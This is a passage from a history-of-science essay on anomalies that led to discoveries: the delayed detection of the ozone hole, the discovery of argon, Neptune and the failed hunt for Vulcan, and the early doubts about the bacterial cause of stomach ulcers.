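Some of this is documented. Schmidt posted a copy of the Prague abstract, which the team submitted months before the British paper came out, and Komhyr and colleagues confirmed the South Pole error in print. But the only source for the claim that staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days is Bhartia and McPeters's own account. Maureen Christie, who wrote a book-length history of ozone research, says in *Antarctic ozone hole* (2009) that the depletion was unexpected and had no obvious explanation when scientists found it. The title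 of her chapter on the discovery includes the words "crucial data backlog", and both groups had such a backlog.

### Which delays could have been avoided

On 10 October 1983, Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to report values of around 200 units and ask whether satellite data could confirm them. He wondered if the eruption of the El Chichón volcano the year before was responsible. Wallops measured ozone with balloons and rockets, but the satellite team was at another NASA centre, Goddard. A manager at Wallops replied that he had forwarded the letter to a colleague, and there is no record that it went any further. In another comment below Schmidt's article, Shanklin says he also wrote to the Satellite Ozone Analysis Center, which collected ground readings for NASA, and never got an answer.

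Even if the letter had reached Goddard, the team could not have confirmed the values in 1983, because it had not yet processed the data. A reading of 200 units would not have surprised the team either. The letter would have been more useful in mid-1984, when the South Pole reading contradicted the satellite and the team needed another ground measurement for comparison. A shared archive in Canada could have provided one, but the British did not send it their Halley Bay data, so NASA could not look up Shanklin's readings there, even though he could look up other stations' readings in the archive's publications.

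McPeters mainly blamed the South Pole error for NASA's failure to report first. The error delayed confirmation by about four months, from June to October 1984, and without it NASA might have announced the hole that year. But slow processing had already delayed the work by eight months, and another eight passed between the abstract and the talk in Prague. NASA could also have reported first if it had processed the data faster or had access to the Halley Bay readings.

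It is harder to say how much harm the screening range did. A check that compared each October with earlier ones might have flagged the loss by 1982, but the instruments were degrading at the time and the team might have blamed them for the low readings. Schmidt blames poor communication between separate groups more than overconfidence in software. He also doubts that the delay changed much. So many people were measuring Antarctic ozone that he thinks one of them would soon have reported the loss, with a similar effect on the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out CFCs.

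## Argon, 1892 to 1895: enlarging a small discrepancy

Argon is an unreactive gas that makes up a little under 1 per cent of the air. The physicist Lord Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay announced its discovery in 1894. The discovery began with two samples of nitrogen whose weights differed by about one part in a thousand. Unlike NASA's team, which had to wait for the next Antarctic spring to resolve its conflicting ozone readings, Rayleigh could change his experiment at any time, and he chose to make the difference larger.

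### A second method, tried only as a check

Rayleigh had spent years weighing gases to test Prout's hypothesis, the idea that every element's atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. He packed a glass globe of about 1.8 litres in ice, filled it with gas to a fixed pressure, and compared its weight full and empty. Rayleigh (1893), in *On the Densities of the Principal Gases*, reported seven weighings of purified air that differed by at most 0.4 milligrams in 2.38 grams.

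To obtain nitrogen, Rayleigh bubbled air through liquid ammonia and then passed it through a red-hot tube, where the oxygen in the air combined with the hydrogen in the ammonia to form water. Acid and drying agents removed the leftover ammonia and the water. The results agreed with one another, and he thought the work was finished. But he then reflected, as he recalled in his 1895 lecture *Argon*, that it is always advisable to use more than one method. So he tried the traditional method, which removes the oxygen with red-hot copper, and fully expected the same answer. The gas he obtained this way was heavier by one part in a thousand, or about 2.3 milligrams in his globe, and the difference became clearer when he repeated the work.

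Rayleigh would not have exposed the problem by repeating the ammonia method alone, because those weighings already agreed with one another. Comparing results between laboratories had not exposed it either. His figure for nitrogen made with copper matched the French physicist Leduc's to within one part in 10,000, but both men had taken their nitrogen from air, so both had unknowingly weighed the same mixture of gases.

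In *Density of Nitrogen*, an 1892 letter to *Nature*, Rayleigh described the two methods and asked chemists to suggest a cause for the discrepancy. The replies were useful, but none identified it. He later admitted that at the time he regarded the discrepancy "only with disgust and impatience".

### Taking all the nitrogen from ammonia

In the lecture, Rayleigh said that one should "magnify a small discrepancy with a view to finding out the explanation", and that experience shows one's first instinct, to get rid of it, is a mistake. To magnify his discrepancy, he needed to know how the two methods differed.

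The copper method only removes oxygen from the air, while the ammonia method also adds nitrogen from the ammonia. Out of every 100 molecules of air, roughly 80 are nitrogen and 20 are oxygen. The reaction makes two nitrogen molecules for every three oxygen molecules it uses, so it replaces the 20 oxygen molecules with about 13 of nitrogen, and about one-seventh of the final gas comes from ammonia. When Rayleigh replaced the air with pure oxygen, all the nitrogen came from ammonia, and the difference grew about fivefold, to half of one per cent.

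If the nitrogen from ammonia caused the difference, raising its share from one-seventh to the whole should have enlarged the difference sevenfold. The observed increase was fivefold, which agrees only roughly, but the first figure, "about 1/1000", was itself approximate.

The result did not show which of the two gases was abnormal, and Rayleigh at first picked the wrong one. He had expected the nitrogen from ammonia to be pure, and when it turned out lighter than the nitrogen from air, he wrote in 1893 that everything pointed to some peculiar state of the nitrogen from ammonia. The abnormal gas was the nitrogen from air, which he was using as the standard.

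### Nitrogen from eight preparations

Rayleigh next varied the rest of the procedure. He removed oxygen from air in three ways and, with Ramsay's help on the later samples, made nitrogen from several chemical compounds. The lecture gives these weights for the gas in the globe:

| Origin | Preparation | Weight (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Hot copper | 2.3103 |
| Air | Hot iron | 2.3100 |
| Air | Ferrous hydrate, without heat | 2.3102 |
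| **Air** | **Mean** | **2.3102** |
| Chemicals | Nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| Chemicals | Nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| Chemicals | Ammonium nitrite, purified at red heat | 2.2987 |
| Chemicals | Urea | 2.2985 |
| Chemicals | Ammonium nitrite, purified cold | 2.2987 |
| **Chemicals** | **Mean** | **2.2990** |

The lightest sample of gas from air weighed 9.9 milligrams more than the heaviest sample from chemicals, while the three samples from air differed by at most 0.3 milligrams. Most of the preparations used red-hot metal, which might have altered the gas, but the two made without heat gave the same weights as the others from the same source.

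Spanos, in *The Discovery of Argon*, applied a modern significance test to 20 figures from Rayleigh's 1894 data and found that the gap was 23 times its standard error. Random scatter cannot account for a gap that large, but a consistent contaminant could, and no statistical test on these weights would have revealed the contaminant.

### The rival explanations

In *On an anomaly encountered in determinations of the density of nitrogen gas*, read to the Royal Society on 19 April 1894, Rayleigh argued that the obvious contaminants did not explain the discrepancy.

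| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Leftover oxygen made the gas from air too heavy | A reagent that absorbs oxygen revealed none, and three different ways of removing oxygen gave the same weight |
| Hydrogen made the gas from chemicals too light | Rayleigh deliberately added hydrogen to nitrogen from air; hot copper oxide removed it, and the weight did not change |
| Some of the nitrogen from chemicals was dissociated, meaning split into single atoms | An electric discharge did not change the weight of either gas, and neither did eight months' storage of the light one |

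Enlarging the discrepancy had made the first explanation, that the gas from air contained leftover oxygen, much harder to defend. The gas needed to contain something like 1 per cent oxygen to account for the original difference. Rayleigh calculated that it needed to be one-thirtieth oxygen to account for the larger one, which would mean that about a sixth of all the oxygen in the original air had remained. Leftover oxygen also could not explain why the weight changed when he altered the ammonia method.

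In one run of the hydrogen test, Rayleigh added enough hydrogen that it would have lowered the weight by about 4 per cent if it had stayed in the gas, eight times the effect he was trying to explain.

Rayleigh and several of his correspondents favoured dissociation as the explanation. Single atoms take up as much room as whole molecules but weigh half as much, so a few of them would make the gas lighter. Chemists told him that such atoms would soon pair up again, so he stored a sample for eight months. The sealed globe's weight could not change in that time, but any pairing would have lowered the pressure, and Rayleigh would have had to let in more gas to restore it. He brought the globe back to the standard pressure and found no change in weight. The discharge experiment is weaker evidence because, as the chemist Carmen Giunta points out in notes to the lecture, any atoms that the discharge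 produced would have vanished long before Rayleigh could weigh them.

Either the nitrogen from air contained something heavy, or the nitrogen from chemicals contained something light and unknown. The second had become hard to believe, because several unrelated compounds would all have had to produce the same light ingredient in nearly the same proportion.

### The arithmetic, and Cavendish's bubble

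The weights fix how much of a heavy gas the air must contain, provided one knows how heavy it is. Suppose the unknown gas is *r* times as dense as nitrogen and makes up a share *x* of the mixture by volume. The mixture is then 1 + *x*(*r* − 1) times as dense as pure nitrogen. The measured ratio was 2.3102 ÷ 2.2990 = 1.0049, so the gas from air was 0.49 per cent heavier, and

*x*(*r* − 1) = 0.0049.

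One equation cannot give both the gas's proportion and its density. Rayleigh and Ramsay (1895), in *Argon, a New Constituent of the Atmosphere*, noted that 0.5 per cent would be enough to explain the discrepancy if the gas were twice as dense as nitrogen, and 1 per cent if it were 1.5 times as dense. Argon turned out to be about 1.43 times as dense, which gives *x* = 0.0049 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.1 per cent. The modern figure is close to 1.2 per cent of air with the oxygen removed.

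In the spring of 1894 Rayleigh asked the chemist James Dewar what evidence there was that all the nitrogen in the air was one substance. Dewar doubted that anyone had done much on the question since Henry Cavendish, and told him to read Cavendish's paper of 1785. Rayleigh was surprised to find that Cavendish had asked the same question. Cavendish had trapped air and extra oxygen above mercury in a bent tube and passed sparks through them for days and weeks. The sparks made the nitrogen combine with oxygen, and potash absorbed the product. After he removed the spare oxygen, a small bubble was left, no more than 1/120 (0.83 per cent) of the nitrogen he had started with. This is not far below the 1.1 per cent in the calculation, and the bubble was probably mostly argon.

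Chemists had several reasons not to pursue Cavendish's bubble for a century. Cavendish wanted to know whether the bulk of the nitrogen was one substance, and the bubble settled that for him by setting an upper limit on anything else. Giunta adds that chemists then had good reason to understand the main components of air before the minor ones, and that even showing the residue to be reproducible would have taken great effort. At his best rate Cavendish consumed about 0.4 cubic centimetres of nitrogen an hour, so collecting a single cubic centimetre of argon would have taken him over 200 hours of sparking. He also had no spectroscope, which later chemists used to identify a gas by the light it gives off. Because argon forms no ordinary compounds, chemists did not come across it in other work. The bubble is close to what Lightman and Gingerich call retrospective recognition, since it was in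 print for 109 years as a small remainder and looked like an anomaly only after Rayleigh had a separate reason to suspect a heavy gas.

### Showing that the gas came from the air

Rayleigh repeated Cavendish's experiment with better equipment, and Ramsay removed the nitrogen with red-hot magnesium. Both were left with a gas that would not react. But each process was long and violent enough that it might have produced the gas, so they tested for this in several ways.

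They varied the amount of air. Fifty cubic centimetres left 0.32 cubic centimetres of residue, adding another 50 brought the total to 0.76, and a run with only 5 left 0.06. The residue was not exactly proportional to the air, but it clearly depended on how much was used. If the residue had been produced in the last stage of sparking, the amount should have been about the same each time.

As a control, Rayleigh and Ramsay also ran both processes on nitrogen made from chemicals, which should have left no gas behind. In one sparking experiment, three litres left 3.3 cubic centimetres, while the same volume of nitrogen from air would have left about 30. They traced the remainder to an accidental air leak and to argon dissolved in the water over which they had collected their gases. They checked the second cause with carbon dioxide. Eleven litres collected over water picked up 110 cubic centimetres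 of other gases, compared with about 4 when they kept the water out.

In the most direct test, which involved no chemical reaction with nitrogen, Rayleigh and Ramsay drew air through a chain of clay tobacco pipes in a partial vacuum. Light gases escape through porous clay more easily than heavy ones, so the small fraction that reached the far end should have been richer in any heavy ingredient. Nitrogen prepared from it was heavier than usual in all six runs, by 1.4 to 4.9 milligrams, and they stated that they had made no other runs.

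### A gas with no place in the periodic table

Ramsay gave a preliminary account of the gas on 13 August 1894, according to APS's *Lord Rayleigh and the Discovery of Argon*. He and Rayleigh did not publicly suggest it was an element until the following January, after they had measured the speed of sound in it. The speed of sound in a gas and the gas's density give the ratio of the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. This ratio is about 1.4 for gases such as oxygen, whose molecules have two atoms, and in theory 1.67 for a gas of single atoms. For argon they found about 1.65. Since argon was about 20 times as dense as hydrogen, its atomic weight had to be about 40.

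Chemists arranged the elements in order of atomic weight, in columns with similar properties, and there was no gap at 40 for argon. Potassium (39.1) and calcium (40.0), both reactive metals, were already there, and no column existed for an element that combined with nothing. Rayleigh and Ramsay considered whether argon might be a mixture of two elements whose weights would fit the table, but it had definite melting and boiling points, as a pure substance does.

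Dewar and Dmitri Mendeleev, the main author of the periodic table, argued that argon was a form of nitrogen with three atoms to the molecule, which would have left the table intact. Such a gas would be 21 times as dense as hydrogen, but Ramsay's measurements were all below 20. Rayleigh pointed out that ordinary nitrogen could have lowered the density from 21 to the measured value only if it made up about 14 per cent of the samples, and a spectroscope could easily detect 2 per cent. The specific heat ratio of 1.65 was also evidence against a three-atom molecule, although some chemists distrusted the physical theory behind that argument.

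More discoveries settled the matter. Ramsay found helium on Earth in 1895 and then neon, krypton and xenon, which together with argon filled a new column of the periodic table. According to Spanos, Mendeleev gave up the nitrogen theory in 1903 and cited these gases among his reasons. Argon still had a higher atomic weight than potassium, even though it had to come before potassium in the table. Henry Moseley resolved this by reordering the elements by atomic number, which is 18 for argon and 19 for potassium.

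Giunta (2001) observes in *Argon and the Periodic System* that "the piece that would not fit" was also the evidence that various researchers were prepared to discount as they came to terms with the new gases. The chemists had some excuse, because the periodic table had successfully organised dozens of elements. But their objection concerned what the gas was, and gave no reason to doubt the difference in weight or the result with the clay pipes.

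### When enlarging a discrepancy helps

The same procedure could work wherever an experimenter controls the conditions. The experimenter measures the same quantity by two methods that have as little in common as possible. If the results differ by more than the scatter within each method, the experimenter lists the differences between the methods and increases them one at a time. If the gap grows as one factor increases, that suggests the cause is that factor or something that changes with it. The experimenter then replaces other parts of the procedure and checks whether the gap remains.

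An artefact can also grow, so growth alone does not show that an effect is real. If Rayleigh's ammonia had carried a light impurity, taking all the nitrogen from ammonia would also have enlarged the difference. Nitrogen from other chemical sources made that explanation implausible. The Parkes astronomers learned to produce perytons themselves, which helped prove that the signals were an artefact.

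The size of a discrepancy doesn't show whether it comes from a new substance or from contamination. In June 1894 Rayleigh and Ramsay prepared nitrogen from urea, and it weighed about 25 milligrams more than nitrogen from air, more than twice the gap they were trying to explain. They found no free oxygen in it and only a trace of carbon, but an earlier batch had corroded the mercury in their pump and smelled like a dead rat. Urea gas that they had passed over hot metal weighed the same as nitrogen from the other chemicals, so they attributed the excess to contamination.

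Enlarging a discrepancy also requires something the researcher can adjust. Bell could not make a pulsar brighter, and the British Antarctic Survey could not remove more ozone, so both had to look for the same effect in older records. Even in a laboratory, the work usually yields little. Giunta notes that tracking down such a discrepancy normally reveals a flaw in one of the methods, and that the result is often not worth publishing.

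## Uranus and Mercury: two orbital errors with opposite solutions

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury did not move quite as Newton's law of gravitation predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed the error in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had told them to look. In 1859 he attributed a much smaller error in Mercury's orbit to unseen matter near the Sun, but nobody ever found enough of it. Einstein explained Mercury's error in 1915 by replacing Newton's law.

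Rayleigh could enlarge his discrepancy by changing the gas, but astronomers could not experiment on the planets. They had only the residual, the difference between the observed motion and the motion the theory predicted. Le Verrier made the problem solvable by assuming that the theory was right and calculating what unseen cause would produce the residual.

### Seven unknowns

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then learned that earlier observers had recorded it 17 times, mistaking it for a star, so they could trace its path back to 1690. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled tables of its motion, could not fit one orbit to both the old and the new positions. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how the error in the planet's predicted position shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s. By then it was between 50 and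 100 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

Bouvard suspected that the old observations of Uranus were wrong, but new ones soon disagreed with his tables too. A comet strike around 1781 could not explain the errors, because one collision could not keep changing the orbit for decades. Neither a large moon nor a resisting medium in space fitted the whole record. The remaining explanations were another planet or a law of gravity that changed at great distances from the Sun.

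Le Verrier began by checking the calculation. He recomputed the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, reanalysed the old observations and selected 262 newer ones, as Laskar (2017) recounts in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*. The error became smaller but still far exceeded the uncertainty of the observations. He would consider changing the law of gravitation only as a last resort, because people had blamed that law for unexplained motions before and closer study had always proved them wrong. So he kept Newton's law and gave up the auxiliary assumption that all the planets were known.

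Astronomers normally calculated how a known planet disturbs another. Le Verrier had to solve the inverse problem, working backwards from the disturbance to the planet. Krajnović counts seven unknowns. Three are the new planet's mass, its orbital period and the date when it lined up with Uranus. The other four describe the orbit Uranus would follow without the new planet. Le Verrier could not take those four from the existing tables, because Bouvard had fitted the tables to positions that the unseen planet had already disturbed. Neptune's pull alone would have shifted Uranus by nearly 550 arcseconds, but a slightly wrong orbit for Uranus hid most of the shift in the early 1800s.

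A heavy, distant planet also has much the same effect as a lighter, closer one, so Le Verrier started by guessing the distance. He used the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no theory behind it, which gives the planets' distances from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2<sup>*n*</sup> times the Earth's. Uranus fits at *n* = 6, and *n* = 7 gives 38.8. He also assumed that the new planet orbited in the same plane as the Earth. He could then look for the mass and position that left the smallest errors in the predicted path of Uranus, and refine the distance afterwards.

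### The right place and the wrong orbit

On 31 August 1846 Le Verrier published a full orbit and current position for the planet, and added that a good telescope should show it as a disc about 3 arcseconds wide. He wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, who received the letter on 23 September and searched that night. Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they found one that was not on the chart. By the next night that object had moved. Laskar puts the error in Le Verrier's predicted longitude at 52 arcminutes, just under a degree.

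John Couch Adams, a young mathematician at Cambridge, had used similar methods but published nothing before the discovery. A note that he supposedly left at Greenwich in October 1845 gives a position within 2 degrees of Neptune's, but historians dispute its date, and his other predictions varied by some 20 degrees. James Challis, who was searching from Cambridge, recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August 1846 without recognising it. He started to compare the two nights' lists but stopped at star 39, satisfied that his method worked, and so never reached Neptune, which was number 49.

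Astronomers soon worked out Neptune's real orbit, partly from two sightings in 1795. It differed greatly from the prediction, as Krajnović's figures show:

| | Le Verrier's prediction | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Orbital period (years) | 217 | 165 |
| Eccentricity (0 = circle) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 1/9,300 | 1/19,400 |

Le Verrier had stated that the average distance must lie between 35.0 and 37.9, so his error limits were much too narrow. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident". He was right that the predicted orbit was wrong, but the accuracy of the predicted position owed little to luck. Le Verrier replied that he had placed the planet too far away but also made it too heavy, and that the two errors offset each other. Nothing would have offset an error in direction, so the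 data fixed the direction much more tightly than the distance. He added that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only between about 1812 and 1842. The elongated orbit he had calculated brought the predicted planet fairly close to the real one in that period, and observers needed only the direction to find it.

### Mercury's extra 38 arcseconds

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. Seen from the Earth, it advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) lists modern values for the causes, with 5,026 arcseconds from a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis and about 531 from the pull of the other planets. That leaves about 43 arcseconds, less than 1 per cent of the total.

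Le Verrier could detect such a small excess because astronomers had timed Mercury's transits, its passages across the face of the Sun, since 1697. His calculations disagreed with some of these timings by minutes, and he did not believe that experienced observers had made such large mistakes. In 1859 he found that adding 38 arcseconds a century to the motion of the perihelion brought the calculated time of every transit to within a second of the observed time. Simon Newcomb repeated the analysis in 1882 with improved calculations and a longer series of transits. *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) gives his result as 42.95 arcseconds a century.

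As with Uranus, Le Verrier first looked for an error in what astronomers thought they knew. Making Venus a tenth heavier would have produced the extra motion, but it would also have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis faster than observations allowed. He therefore proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit. He was puzzled that nobody had seen such a planet cross the Sun, so he suggested there might be many small bodies instead.

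This problem was less well posed than the first. The error in Uranus's position had risen and fallen over decades, and the timing of those changes showed where the unseen planet was. Mercury's excess was a steady drift that a single number described. Either a heavy body close to the Sun or a lighter one nearer to Mercury could produce it, just as Rayleigh's one equation allowed many combinations of density and proportion for his unknown gas. An observer could not work out from the drift where to point a telescope on a given night.

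### The search for Vulcan

In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small body cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier wondered why Lescarbault had waited nine months to report it. He travelled to the doctor's home unannounced, examined his instruments, questioned him in detail and was convinced. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan.

Observers reported many other sightings. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of supposed transits by unknown bodies between 1761 and 1865. In 1878, James Watson and Lewis Swift each reported finding inner planets. But Asaph Hall noted in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894) that nobody had confirmed any of these claims to astronomers' satisfaction. He also objected that bodies heavy enough to explain Mercury's motion would disturb other planets.

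*Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) finds that a Vulcan with one-seventeenth of Mercury's mass could not have produced the anomalous shift in Mercury's perihelion. Vulcan would have needed about 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and a planet that large would have been visible since antiquity.

A ring or cloud of fine matter was harder to rule out because no single body in it had to be visible. The mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson wrote that Newcomb and Hugo von Seeliger had shown that such matter could explain most of the anomaly. Its mass was plausible, and it could also account for the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the sky along the plane of the planets' orbits. Hall's objection applied here too, since the matter would pull on every inner planet, but supporters of this explanation could adjust how the matter was spread out. The best evidence against it came later,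 from general relativity, which accounts for the whole excess to within the uncertainty of about one arcsecond in Berche and Medina's figures. Any such matter can therefore contribute very little, though this argument works only for someone who already accepts relativity.

### Changing the exponent

Hall tried changing the law instead. In Newton's law the force falls with the square of the distance. If it falls with the power 2 + δ, where δ is very small, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about πδ radians per revolution. Hall found that an exponent of 2.00000016 would explain Mercury's motion. With δ = 0.00000016 the advance is about 0.104 arcseconds per revolution, and Mercury makes about 415 revolutions a century:

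0.104 × 415 ≈ 43 arcseconds.

Hall showed that changing the exponent would not alter the tilt of Mercury's orbit and would barely affect its period, but said that astronomers still had to compare the change with observations. It failed because, as Berche and Medina note, the same exponent gave wrong predictions for other planets. Under Hall's law, the perihelion of every nearly circular orbit advances by the same angle per revolution, whatever the orbit's size, so the Earth's perihelion would advance by about 10 extra arcseconds a century.

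Einstein's theory of general relativity, which he completed in 1915, gives a different formula. The advance per revolution, in radians, is

6π*GM* / (*c*<sup>2</sup>*p*),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light and *p* a length that describes the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury *p* is 55.46 million kilometres. The result is about 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 a century. Because *p* is larger for more distant planets, the Earth gains only about 4 arcseconds a century.

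Hall had chosen his exponent to produce the 43 arcseconds, but Einstein could not adjust his formula to fit, because other measurements had already fixed every quantity in it. His result could easily have been wrong, as those of other theories were. Berche and Medina quote a review according to which early attempts to apply special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, gave only one-sixth of the observed advance. A theory of gravity that Gunnar Nordström proposed in 1912 gave a shift one-sixth the size of the observed one, in the wrong direction.

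### Lakatos's core and belt

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, described when scientists may protect a theory from an anomaly. He argued that they work within research programmes, each with a "hard core" of principles that its members agree not to blame when a prediction fails. They may instead adjust or replace a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around the core. In the Newtonian programme, the core consisted of the laws of motion and gravitation, and the belt included assumptions about the number of planets and the reliability of the telescopes.

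To show how far such protection can go, Lakatos imagined a planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian proposes an unseen planet. When no telescope finds it, he proposes that a dust cloud hides it, and when a satellite finds no dust, he questions the satellite's instruments. Lakatos did not regard this as cheating, because each proposal made a new, testable claim. Early critics of Newton's theory pointed to many anomalies, and its supporters turned one after another into evidence for it, which they could not have done if they had given up at the first failure.

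Lakatos judged a research programme by whether its adjustments predict anything new and whether observers confirm at least some of those predictions. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments keep meeting both conditions, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Le Verrier's adjustment for Uranus predicted a planet at a stated position, and Galle found it. The website MantlePlumes uses Neptune as its example of the progressive case and the planet proposed inside Mercury's orbit as its example of the degenerating one.

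That verdict on Vulcan depends on when it is made. The Vulcan hypothesis did more than explain away the failure, since it implied transits that astronomers could watch for. In January 1860 it had a definite prediction and a reported sighting, and looked much like the Neptune hypothesis. Lakatos required only occasional confirmation and set no deadline for it, so an astronomer in 1880 could not have used his test to decide whether to spend another year searching. He accepted that people often recognise an observation as decisive only decades later. Even if Mercury had refuted Newton's theory, he wrote, "only Einstein's theory made us reject it".

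General relativity passes the test more clearly because it made several predictions. It predicted that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and British expeditions measured roughly that during the eclipse of 1919. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit had been known since 1859, so it was not a new finding in the same sense, but it was still strong evidence because Einstein had not adjusted the theory to fit it.

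### Could anyone have known before 1915?

In 1859 the evidence favoured treating Mercury like Uranus. Le Verrier had found the residual in Mercury's orbit by the same methods he had used on Uranus, and thirteen years earlier an unseen planet had explained Uranus's. Every previous attempt to blame Newton's law had also failed. Le Verrier reasonably expected unseen matter again, although one success is a small sample.

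Astronomers at the time could see differences between the two cases. Neptune was faint and far away, so it was easy to overlook, but a planet near the Sun should have crossed the Sun's face regularly. Each year without a confirmed transit made Vulcan less likely. By 1894 Hall thought that no satisfactory explanation remained. He reasoned that any flaw in Newton's law would probably show up first in fast-moving bodies, such as the Moon and Mercury. The law did turn out to be flawed, though not in the way Hall proposed.

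An astronomer in the 1890s could therefore have known that the search for a planet was failing, but not that the law of gravity was wrong, because diffuse matter was still a serious possibility. The 43 arcseconds also didn't indicate which new law to try. It made sense to divide the effort, which didn't require anyone to accept a new theory of gravity. Hall's attempt took only three journal pages. Astronomers in the 1890s didn't know the right answer, unlike researchers who test AI agents on simulated data with altered force laws.

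### A test that was not the motive

*Testing gravity with the two-body problem* (2020) states that Einstein derived general relativity mainly to make gravity consistent with special relativity, not to explain puzzling observations. In 1907 he began from the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Ni, however, counts Mercury's anomaly among the things that led to the theory.

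Both descriptions are partly right. Einstein knew about the anomaly early on, and in December 1907 he wrote to Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the advance from a draft of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds. He kept working on the draft for two more years and gave it up mainly for other reasons. He checked his equations against Mercury's motion, among other results, but did not build them from it.

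The anomaly was useful because Le Verrier and Newcomb had measured it carefully. They had subtracted every known influence on Mercury's orbit and published the residual, which others could use without sharing their views about its cause. Le Verrier's explanation was wrong, but his residual helped to confirm general relativity 56 years later.

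## Stomach ulcers and bacteria: pursuing an idea most specialists rejected

*Helicobacter pylori* is a spiral bacterium that lives in the human stomach and is a major cause of peptic ulcers, open sores in the stomach or the duodenum (the first part of the intestine). Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed the bacterium in 1979. He and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, soon suspected that it caused ulcers, but most specialists thought they were wrong. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended treating ulcers with antibiotics, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize.

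After the discovery of Neptune, astronomers had readily believed in another unseen planet. Doctors, however, doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach, because they had learned as students that it was too acidic.

### A thin blue line

In June 1979 Warren examined a routine biopsy from a stomach with severe gastritis, or inflammation of the lining. *Helicobacter*, his Nobel lecture (Warren, 2005), describes a thin blue line on the surface of the tissue that looked to him like bacteria at high magnification. His colleagues could not see the bacteria until he tried a silver stain he had been testing on other bacteria, which made them obvious even at low magnification. His colleagues then agreed that the bacteria were there, but doubted their importance and challenged him to find more cases. He eventually found the bacteria in about a third of stomach biopsies.

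Warren had better samples than earlier pathologists. When surgeons removed a stomach, preservative soaked into it slowly, and any bacteria broke down before the preservative reached them. The flexible endoscope, a tube passed down the throat, let doctors take small samples and preserve them at once. When Warren looked at surgical specimens again, he found the bacteria only along the cut edge, where the preservative had acted quickly. They were mixed with decaying bacteria, and he thought earlier pathologists would have dismissed the mixture as contamination. This helped him answer the common objection that somebody would already have described the bacteria if they existed.

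Researchers had in fact reported stomach bacteria since the nineteenth century, but according to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, they could not find them reliably and never grew them in a laboratory. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter Connections*, Marshall (2018) shows a spiral organism that Susumu Ito found in a biopsy of his own stomach and published in a well-known handbook in 1966. Warren remarks that even the people who described such bacteria mostly regarded them as curiosities.

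### Palmer's negative study

In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining of any of them. He had used a general tissue stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Freedberg and Barron had warned about that stain in a 1940 paper, which Palmer cited. Many later accounts say that his study ended research on bacteria and ulcers for a generation.

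*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) tested this claim by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in detail, while 145 contained the word "acid". Researchers had therefore largely dropped the idea before Palmer published. The search excluded other languages and relied on database labels partly assigned by software, but the difference is too large for a few missed papers to explain.

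Researchers had other reasons to lose interest in bacteria. Some had blamed particular bacteria for ulcers early in the century, but others could not reproduce their results. Starting in 1943, surgeons found that they could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Doctors saw a sharp rise in ulcers among soldiers during the Second World War and attributed many of the cases to stress.

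### The culture left over Easter

Marshall met Warren in 1981, when Marshall needed a research project and disliked the one his superiors had suggested. Warren wanted biopsies from parts of the stomach away from any ulcer, because an ulcer changes the tissue around it. Marshall could supply them. In 1982 they took samples from 100 consecutive patients who came for endoscopy. Warren examined the tissue without knowing the patients' diagnoses, and the hospital's microbiologists tried to grow the bacteria.

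According to Science-Based Medicine, the first 34 attempts to grow the bacteria failed, although the laboratory varied the temperature and nutrients. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* explains that the staff treated the samples like ordinary throat swabs or faecal specimens and threw the plates away if nothing unusual had grown in 48 hours. Thagard (1997) adds in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* that some incubators were faulty.

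On the Thursday before Easter, the laboratory set up culture plates from another patient. An outbreak of resistant bacteria in the hospital had overworked the staff, so nobody checked the plates on Saturday. Marshall (2012) recalls that when they looked on Tuesday, after the four-day holiday, colonies had appeared. From then on they incubated the plates for longer, and bacteria grew from several more samples.

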